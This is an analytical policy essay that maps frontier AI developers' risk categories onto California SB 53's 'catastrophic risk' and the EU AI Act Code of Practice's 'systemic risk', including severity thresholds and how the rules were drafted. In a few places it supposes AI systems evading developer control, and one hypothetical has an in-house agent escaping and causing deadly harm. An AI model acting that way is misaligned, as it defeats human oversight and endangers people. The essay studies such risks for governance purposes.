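# Mapping AI developers' risk categories onto the legal definitions of catastrophic and systemic risk

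## What the laws require and which categories developers already had

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In September 2023, some of them began publishing safety policies that no law required. A typical policy names a handful of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and states what the company will do when a model develops them. Twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

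Two laws have since introduced their own definitions of risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (OpenAI's documents call it the TFAIA), concerns "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk that a model does one of a few listed things and thereby contributes to mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss in a single incident. The European Union's AI Act concerns "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models, affects the EU market and can spread at scale. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how a developer can meet the AI Act's duties. Neither law adopted the developers' own categories, so each developer has to map its categories onto the relevant parts of the law.

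### Who falls under each regime, and since when

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The statute, available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties that involve risk categories apply only to large developers. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions.

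The European threshold is ten times lower. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts it at 10^25 operations and lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models above it. The Act presumes that models above the threshold pose systemic risk, and their providers must assess and mitigate that risk whatever their revenue. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which deals with dangerous capabilities, is relevant only to providers of such models.

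The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The timetable after that, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets it out, has three dates:

- From 2 August 2025, newly released models had to comply.
- From 2 August 2026, the Commission could enforce the rules.
- By 2 August 2027, providers must bring models released before August 2025 into line.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Signatures from smaller companies may mean little here, because signing that chapter is optional for companies that have no systemic-risk models and no plans to build one, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta is not on the list, having announced in July 2025 that it would not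 sign, as CSET reported. The Act still binds Meta, which must demonstrate compliance by other means.

Sources differ slightly on the legal effect of signing the Code. CSET describes a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states among its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that maps its risk categories poorly onto the legal definitions therefore can't rely on its signature alone to show compliance.

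### The documents, and where a risk category appears in them

In its SB 53 findings, California's legislature described developers' voluntary policies as an industry best practice but said that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. The law makes the practice mandatory and adds reporting requirements.

A large frontier developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, and risk categories matter most in three: the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations based on those assessments, and the risks of using models inside the company. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot drop a category without publicly explaining the change.

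Every frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* with each new or substantially modified frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in the system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a model. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, which the public does not see.

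The Code of Practice also has two main documents. The first, the *Safety and Security Framework*, describes how a signatory assesses and limits systemic risk in general. Risk categories enter it through "systemic risk tiers", graded levels of danger that the signatory must define for each systemic risk it identifies. For some risks a signatory may use other criteria if tiers don't suit, but not for the four specified systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. In the Framework, the signatory must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached so far.

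In the *Model Report*, the signatory applies the Framework to one model. It describes how it searched for systemic risks, which ones it found, how probable and severe it judges them to be, and why it considers them acceptable. The report must include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market.

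The framework and transparency report that California requires are public, subject to redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons. But signatories of the Code send their full documents to the AI Office and publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on scrutiny. It also matters for mapping, because a developer's reasons for treating one of its categories as covering a European risk may appear only in a Model Report that nobody outside the AI Office reads.

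### Why developers sort by capability and the laws by harm

A capability threshold describes the level of ability at which a developer treats a model as seriously dangerous and strengthens its safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, had a threshold named CBRN-3. A model reached it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. The definition does not specify a number of deaths.

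Developers have a practical reason to define risk categories by what a model can do. A company can test before release whether a model gives a novice useful laboratory advice, but it can't observe how many people would die as a result, because that depends on who uses the model, what else they need, and how well the authorities respond. Legislatures define risk by the harm they want to prevent because they can't foresee every ability that future models will have.

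A *threat model* is a plausible path from an ability to a harm, and Google builds its thresholds from such paths. It identifies the main foreseeable ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum set of capabilities the model would need for each. Google calls these sets "Critical Capability Levels". Meta based its thresholds more directly on harms. It listed catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could produce them, and set its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a scenario.

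Both regimes accept capability as a stand-in for harm. SB 53 calls for thresholds that identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. A signatory to the Code must also justify how its tiers keep each risk acceptable. SB 53 requires a developer only to describe its approach to thresholds, so a developer could satisfy its wording by clearly describing a weak threshold.

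### The developers' categories at the end of 2025

The table below shows the voluntary frameworks that seven developers had in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, as METR recorded them. Several have changed since. For example, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

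| Developer | Voluntary framework | Risk categories | Grading of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" capability |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research and development; cyber operations | Capability Thresholds, such as CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 |
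| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and development; misalignment | Critical Capability Levels |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks | Moderate, high and critical risk |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Numerical thresholds and metrics |
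| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research and development | Low, medium, high and critical risk |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN weapons proliferation; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research and development | Critical Capability Thresholds |

(Microsoft's framework happens to share its title with the document that OpenAI later wrote for legal compliance.)

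All seven developers covered chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks in some form. OpenAI and Meta listed no radiological or nuclear category, although both legal regimes include those weapons. Only Google listed harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its list earlier in the year.

The largest mismatch concerns AI systems that do AI research. METR counts this among the three most common threat models in the twelve policies, and five of the seven developers in the table had a category for it. Neither regime lists it as a separate risk. The Code mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models as one way loss of control could happen, and SB 53 has only a clause on models that evade the control of their developer or user. Conversely, only xAI among the seven developers had a category called "loss of control".

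### The mapping task

Mapping has three parts:

1. For each element of a legal definition, find the developer category that answers it. Harmful manipulation in the Code leads to a category at Google and to none at Amazon.
2. For each developer category, find its legal basis. Amazon's category for automated AI research has to attach to loss of control, if it attaches to anything.
3. List what is left over on either side. A legal element without a category is a risk that the developer may not be assessing. A category without a legal basis is one that the developer keeps by choice.

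Two parties can both write "cyber" and mean different attackers, targets or amounts of damage, so the comparison has to cover definitions and thresholds as well as names.

A developer with no older categories would have an easier time. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft for a hypothetical company, takes most of its structure from the Code and uses SB 53 as a secondary source. Mistral AI was in a similar position. It signed the Code, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the companies that had promised a safety framework and had not published one. OpenAI and Anthropic had years of tests and internal procedures tied to their existing categories, and both later wrote separate compliance frameworks alongside their voluntary ones.

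### What a wrong mapping can cost

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue. Failure to publish a compliant framework is a violation, so leaving out part of the legal definition risks a penalty. A developer also commits a violation if it breaks its own framework, even where the broken promise went beyond what the statute required. This gives companies a reason to keep categories without a legal basis out of the document they publish as their framework.

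The maximum penalty of $1 million is modest, at about 0.2% of a year's revenue even for a company that only just passes the revenue test. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that amendments cut it from $10 million. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed much larger penalties, up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* (2025).

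SB 53 also forbids every frontier developer, large or not, to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk, although the penalty clause names only large developers. If a company announces that it has assessed a model for catastrophic risk, but its categories omit one of the acts on the statutory list, the announcement could be misleading even if the company ran every test it mentions. The statute exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and a written mapping that gives reasons would presumably help a developer show both.

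In Europe the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall. Under the Code, a signatory may release a model only once it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, and that decision doesn't take into account risks the signatory never identified.

A legal risk that fits none of a developer's categories is a safety problem as well as a legal one. Developers organise their tests by category, and test results trigger their safeguards. Without a category for a risk, a company may have no test to show that a model has become dangerous in that respect. Testing was patchy even for familiar dangers when the Code appeared. In July 2025, CSET cited a review that found substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism, at fewer than half of the companies it covered.

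## The two legal tests, element by element

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence that contains numerical thresholds and a closed list of model behaviours. The AI Act also defines systemic risk in one long sentence, but without thresholds or a list, so the Code of Practice adds a four-part appendix to make the definition usable.

### California's six conditions

Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

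1. It is "a foreseeable and material risk".
2. It comes from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model.
3. That activity "will materially contribute" to the harm.
4. The harm would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost over $1 billion in damaged or lost property.
5. The harm arises "from a single incident".
6. In that incident, a frontier model does one of the things on a short list.

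The list has three entries. The first is a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is a model carrying out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is a model evading the control of its developer or user.

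A risk has to meet every condition, so a developer can rule it out by showing that it fails one. For example, if a model helps someone build a radiological device that would injure 40 people at most, the harm is below the threshold. Swaying an election is not on the list, so that risk is excluded however great the damage.

The statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material" or attach a probability to either, so each developer has to decide how unlikely a scenario must be to be excluded. The duty to set thresholds has a lower bar because it concerns capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. A model ought to meet a threshold before anyone has concluded that its risk is material.

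A mapping that covers only released models misses part of the definition, because the four activities in condition 2 include more than deployment. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, and access given mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. But thieves could steal a model that the company only stores, and a model that the company uses only in-house could still attack someone or escape.

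The developer's activity does not have to be the sole or main cause of the harm. If a terrorist group releases a pathogen, the group is chiefly responsible, but the developer may have contributed materially by supplying the model the group used to solve its production problem. The statute has no test for how much contribution is enough.

On the most natural reading, the casualty threshold counts deaths and serious injuries together, so five deaths and 46 serious injuries would meet it. Property can be "tangible or intangible", which suggests that stolen trade secrets or destroyed data could count. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count, because a separate section excludes loss of equity value. It is less clear whether lost income and clean-up costs count, because neither appears in the statute.

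"Incident" has no definition either. If one model drains $300 from each of four million bank accounts over a year, the total passes $1 billion, but a lawyer could count one incident or four million. But SB 53 includes an instruction to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, so a developer that settles every such doubt in its own favour is taking a risk.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk a second time in its whistleblower protections. The two definitions are nearly identical, but the second refers to foundation models, with no minimum training compute. An employee may therefore be protected when reporting a danger from one of a frontier developer's smaller models, which the company's published framework need not cover.

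### The three exclusions

Developers will probably use the exclusion for public information more than any other. It covers risks from information that a model outputs if the public can already get that information "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore compare its model's answers with textbooks, journals and websites, but it can't dismiss a risk on the ground that a rival's chatbot already gives the same answer.

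The form of the information matters too. Suppose a model assembles a working laboratory protocol from public details scattered across forty papers. If no similar protocol exists elsewhere, the exclusion wouldn't apply. The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't cover the risk that a model carries out an attack itself.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, but not that of state agencies or foreign governments. Under a related clause, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

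The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. It nearly repeats condition 3, but concerns the model's own part in the harm rather than the developer's activity. If a manufacturer builds a model into its factory software and a bug in the manufacturer's own code causes an explosion, the model's developer can rely on the exclusion.

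### From SB 1047 to the final wording

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required much more than disclosure. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounted in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a 16 July 2025 hearing, developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, and adopt reasonable safeguards subject to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state Board of Frontier Models.

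In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill didn't rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He then convened a working group, which reported in June 2025, and SB 53 was an attempt to turn its recommendations into law. The definition of catastrophic risk changed a good deal between the July version of the bill and the statute:

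| Element | Bill in July 2025 | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Economic harm | Over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, without equity value |
| Event | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A single incident |
| Models | Foundation models | Frontier models |
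| The model's part | The incident involves a "dangerous capability" | The model does one of the listed things |
| Weapons | Expert-level assistance | The same |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting one or assisting in one | Conducting one without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, without meaningful human oversight |
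| Evading control | Included | Included |
| Exclusions | None | Three |

Most of these changes narrow the definition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the narrowing to opponents' concerns in its second *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet would oppose it unless the legislature amended it.

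Halving the casualty figure, by contrast, widens the definition to include smaller disasters. The committee doesn't mention this change in its list of changes, and its summary describes the test as "more than 50 deaths", which leaves out the injured and makes the law look narrower than it is.

The July bill defined a dangerous capability as a model's capacity to do something harmful, which is close to how developers define their own categories. The September amendments folded that term into the definition of catastrophic risk, and the statute now refers to an incident in which a model does something harmful. To map a capability category onto the statute, developers therefore have to connect it to a scenario in which a model uses the capability.

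The law still covers capabilities elsewhere. The committee drew on the working group's report for its July amendments, which required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols. The statute kept a weaker version of that duty.

The legislature also deleted "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have covered the year-long theft from four million accounts. A court could still stretch "single incident" to cover the theft, given the instruction to construe the act liberally, but the narrower reading looks stronger because the legislature removed the broader wording.

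### The European definition

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which Samwald and colleagues reprint in the Code, has three requirements:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
2. It has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach. It can also come from negative effects, actual or reasonably foreseeable, on one of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole.
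3. It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's provider, through the companies that build products on the model, to their users.

The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no figure for either.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. This standard rises as models improve, so a capability that was exceptional in 2024 may be ordinary in 2026. On a strict reading, a danger that ordinary models already pose isn't specific to the most advanced ones and so falls outside the definition of systemic risk.

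The two laws have different baselines. Under SB 53, a developer may compare its model with what the public can learn without AI, while under a strict reading of the AI Act, the most advanced models are compared with weaker ones. If older chatbots already give dangerous advice that no book or website contains, SB 53's public-information exclusion doesn't apply to that advice, but it might fail the AI Act's test of being specific to high-impact capabilities.

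The Act's grammar also leaves unclear whether the risk, the impact or the negative effects must be able to spread. Samwald and colleagues interpret the Act as requiring that the impact can spread. On that reading, a disaster confined to one place could fail to meet the definition unless its consequences spread through supply chains, markets or public services.

### How the Code fills in the definition

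Appendix 1 of the Code has four parts, covering types of risk, their nature, their sources, and the four specified systemic risks.

The types of risk repeat the Act's five interests and add examples that signatories must draw on when they look for risks. These examples are much broader than anything in SB 53 and include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to public mental health, concentration of power, harm to animals and the environment, and child sexual abuse material.

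The appendix separates a risk's essential characteristics from its contributing ones. The essential ones are the Act's three requirements. The six contributing ones are that the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, materialises quickly, sets off further harms, is hard to reverse, and lets a few actors do disproportionate damage. The Code doesn't fix how many of these six a risk must have. They inform the signatory's judgement but can't replace the essential three.

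The longest part covers the sources of risk. It lists 14 capabilities, ten "propensities" (tendencies of a model to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving people), and 13 features of the model or its surroundings, such as access to tools or the number of users. Many of the developers' own categories appear in this list, including offensive cyber capabilities, CBRN capabilities and the ability to automate AI research. A developer's capability category, taken literally, therefore corresponds to a source of systemic risk, and the developer still has to name the risk it leads to.

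The four specified systemic risks are, in short:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling someone to distort behaviour or beliefs strategically, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

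Under the Code's glossary, whatever follows the word "including", or a variation of it, is the minimum that a term covers. The entries for CBRN and cyber offence both "include" significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. A developer's category that covers only help for beginners would therefore be an incomplete match, because it leaves out the greater impact.

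Where Appendix 1 is unclear, signatories must interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm, the Act's definition of systemic risk, and any guidance from the AI Office.

### Two routes to a systemic risk

The four specified risks apply to every signatory automatically. A signatory doesn't have to establish that they meet the Act's three requirements, and it can't drop a risk because its model seems weak in that area.

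The signatory must identify any other systemic risk through a structured process. It first compiles a list of candidates from the five types of risk, considering general research, information about its own and similar models, reports of serious incidents and near misses, and anything relevant that the AI Office or its scientific panel has communicated. It then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate and decides on that basis which ones are systemic.

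The signatory itself decides whether its model poses systemic risks beyond the specified four, and it may find none. But its Model Report must describe how it searched, so the AI Office can at least question that finding. SB 53 requires no comparable search, so a Californian developer with a good account of the three listed behaviours has no duty to look for a fourth.

From this point the Code treats the risks from both routes the same way. The signatory develops scenarios for how each risk could occur, gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate", or a table that combines percentage ranges with ranges of damage in euros. A signatory can therefore use numbers, including California's, in the European assessment.

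### Deciding which risks are acceptable

A signatory uses the risk tiers or other criteria in its Framework to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers are based on model capabilities and may also include propensities, risk estimates or other measures.

The signatory then judges each risk separately and the overall systemic risk from the model. Several risks that are tolerable separately might be intolerable together. Developers' frameworks usually have a threshold for each category, so a category-by-category mapping doesn't produce the overall judgement.

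Both judgements must include a safety margin for what the signatory may have got wrong. The model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have failed to bring out its full abilities, and users may find ways around the safeguards.

If the risks aren't acceptable, the signatory must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Each signatory sets its own acceptable level of risk, because the Code doesn't set one.

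SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and then to follow that description. It does not require the risk to be acceptable.

### How the Code arrived at four risks

The AI Office released a first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, according to Flynn's *First Draft Released of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a note from the law firm Arthur Cox. That draft listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, automated AI research and development, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The drafters also asked readers which criteria should make a risk systemic.

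The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cut the list to five. It was published on 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Automated AI research became an example under a broader heading, "loss of human oversight", and also appeared among the sources of risk. The drafters explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves, which is why automated AI research has no entry of its own in the final Code, although many developers treat it as a separate risk.

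The second draft also listed the drafters' criteria for selecting risks. Some came from the Act's definition and others from the nature of the harm, such as its speed and irreversibility. A third group was practical. A risk had to be widely recognised in international frameworks, model providers had to be able to assess it, and someone had to have shown that assessment was feasible. These practical criteria favour risks that developers were already testing for, which may partly explain why weapons and cyberattacks fit the developers' categories so well. They are no longer in the final appendix, except for a reference to international approaches.

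By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination was no longer on the main list. METR's example framework, which draws mainly on that draft, has the same four risks as the final Code. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties organisation, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (CDT, 2025) that recital 110 of the AI Act explicitly mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, yet the draft had all of these on an optional list. The second draft already had privacy on a secondary list. CDT blamed a narrow interpretation of the Act, under which a risk is systemic only if high-impact capabilities cause it.

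The Act's wording partly supports the drafters. A risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a model's wide reach can't make up for failing that requirement. Discrimination fits the requirement badly, because much weaker models discriminate too, and the second draft had traced the risk to models' propensities. CDT's best evidence is the recital. A recital can't override an article, but reading the definition to exclude the legislators' own examples is odd.

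The final Code partly meets the objection. When signatories compile candidate risks, they must consider a set of examples that includes non-discrimination and privacy. They may still conclude that neither risk is systemic for their model.

The rules on risk tiers also changed. The second draft let signatories define tiers by capability, harmful scenarios or expected harm. It required an unacceptable tier for every risk and, where possible, a scale that was comparable between companies. The final Code requires tiers to be based on capabilities and drops the requirement for a comparable scale. Developers can now reuse their existing capability thresholds more easily, but outsiders will find it harder to compare one company's tiers with another's.

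It is less clear whether the four risks matter to a company that hasn't signed, such as Meta. Formally, such a company works from Article 3(65) alone. But the AI Office remarked in the second draft that all providers, signatories or not, need a uniform interpretation of systemic risk, and suggested that the list might belong in its own guidelines. Meta would be unwise to assume it can leave out one of the four without giving reasons.

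### The tests side by side

Each definition covers some risks that the other doesn't. Suppose criminals use a model to stop card payments in several EU countries for a day, causing €300 million in losses and no injuries. SB 53 doesn't cover this, because the loss is too small and humans directed the attack, but a signatory of the Code has to assess such a scenario under cyber offence.

Suppose an American developer uses an AI agent only in-house, and the agent escapes the developer's control and causes an explosion in Texas that kills 60 people. If the developer could have foreseen a material risk of this, the case fits SB 53's definition. It may not meet the AI Act's definition, since the effect on the EU market could be slight and might not spread. A signatory to the Code would still have to assess loss of control, because the Code specifies it as a systemic risk.

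A developer therefore can't map its categories to the stricter law alone. The Code's list is broader overall, but its four specified risks don't separately list murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model.

| Element | SB 53: catastrophic risk | AI Act and Code: systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | No number; "significant impact" |
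| Shape of the event | A single incident | Impact that can spread at scale across the value chain |
| List of risks | Closed: three entries for model behaviour | Open: four specified risks, plus any others that the signatory identifies |
| Kinds of harm | Death, serious injury, property | Also fundamental rights, public security and society as a whole |
| Place of the harm | No limit in the definition | Must affect the EU market |
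| Humans misusing a model | Covered for weapons; cyberattacks and other listed crimes count only without meaningful human oversight | Covered |
| Baseline for comparison | Public information from sources other than foundation models | Capabilities of the most advanced models |
| Exclusions | Public information, lawful federal activity, no material contribution by the model; equity losses don't count | None in the definition |
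| Thresholds | The developer describes its own approach | Capability-based tiers for the four specified risks, with a justification |
| Effect on release | The developer must follow its own framework | The signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable |
| Doubtful wording | Liberal construction, to achieve the act's purposes | Good faith, in light of probability, severity and Article 3(65) |

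## Matching developers' severity thresholds to the legal ones

A severity threshold is the amount of harm above which a risk counts. SB 53 sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Developers' voluntary frameworks mostly had much higher figures or none. To match the legal threshold, a developer can change the definition of serious harm in its existing framework or write a separate compliance framework with its own definition.

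### One document or two

Anthropic published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025. This made it the first major developer to detail its plans for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said that the new framework would serve for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of best practice, even where that differs from the law. The company separated the two partly to keep the voluntary policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, instead of expanding it to cover every legal obligation, according to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

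OpenAI did much the same on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the new document as an application of the relevant parts to specific legal duties. OpenAI warns in the new document that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, because the Preparedness Framework is also meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's evolving practices.

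Google kept a single document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and updated it to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. It mentions neither SB 53 nor the Code, except in a footnote link to Anthropic's compliance announcement. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, tentatively welcomes the lack of a separate compliance framework. The researcher and colleagues don't think Anthropic and OpenAI needed separate ones.

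There is a reasonable case for keeping the compliance framework separate from the voluntary policy. The framework can copy the statute's terms, while the policy concentrates on worse disasters and changes with the science. Separation also serves the company's own interest, because it keeps promises that go beyond the law out of the document that SB 53 makes enforceable.

A company with two frameworks can have two definitions of serious harm, and readers may not know which one governs its tests and safeguards. When a company with a single framework lowers its severity threshold, it comes under pressure to revise everything that depends on that threshold. With two frameworks, it can adopt the statutory definition in one and keep basing its testing programme on the other. I think this is the best argument against separate frameworks, though a single framework doesn't guarantee a good match with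 the legal threshold either, as Google's vague harm levels show.

Anthropic's compliance framework covers nuclear, radiological and cyber risks. But version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, which appeared about two months later, no longer included radiological and nuclear risks or mentioned cyber operations, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They found no explanation in the policy and suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. With the compliance framework in place, Anthropic could narrow its voluntary policy without abandoning the legal categories.

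### How much harm each developer has in mind

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's casualty threshold is at least 40 times California's, and its financial threshold is at least 200 times California's.

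OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is much closer to the law. It uses "systemic" for both SB 53's catastrophic risks and the AI Act's systemic risks. Its definition includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, among them the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident.

That wording leaves out serious injuries, which SB 53 counts, so the figure of 50 fatalities would be narrower than the statute if read alone. But "including" makes the figures examples, so they don't limit what OpenAI must consider. OpenAI also defines "systemic" to cover SB 53's catastrophic risks, so the statutory definition applies, including its coverage of serious injuries. The omission is probably legally harmless, but it could mislead an employee who designs a test around the printed number.

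OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework uses "severe harm" to mean thousands of casualties, but in the newer Frontier Governance Framework the same term must cover incidents with as few as 51 deaths. A reader who applies the older definition to the newer document will misunderstand it.

OpenAI also uses the term "severe risk" in its proposals for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In a commentary, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI A Markup*, the Institute for Security and Technology objects that the provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on this term, which the proposals don't define. It argues that nobody can tell whether such provisions are enforceable until someone defines it.

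Anthropic does not try to match the legal thresholds in version 3.0 of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In a footnote, it says it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense, to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says it addresses statutory thresholds, including SB 53's, in separate compliance frameworks. Version 1.0, from 2023, had tied catastrophe to events of a stated magnitude.

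Yet Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with SB 53's in its June 2026 proposal for a federal law. The two positions are compatible, since a company can support a low threshold for everyone's reporting duties and reserve its own policy for worse disasters. But an assurance about "catastrophic risk" under the voluntary policy isn't an assurance under SB 53, even though both use the same term.

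Google DeepMind distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm but gives no numbers for either. Its Critical Capability Levels concern severe harm. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework added Tracked Capability Levels, with proportionately lighter safeguards, for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher, welcomes the lower levels because they bring safeguards in earlier, but criticizes Google for not explaining where significant CBRN harm ends and severe harm begins.

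The lower levels are a sensible way to accommodate a law with a lower severity threshold. If Google set "significant" at 50 casualties and "severe" at several thousand, it could meet California's definition without treating every covered risk as severe. But the framework gives no figure for either word. It also has Tracked Capability Levels only for CBRN and for a model's stealth and situational awareness, not for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation.

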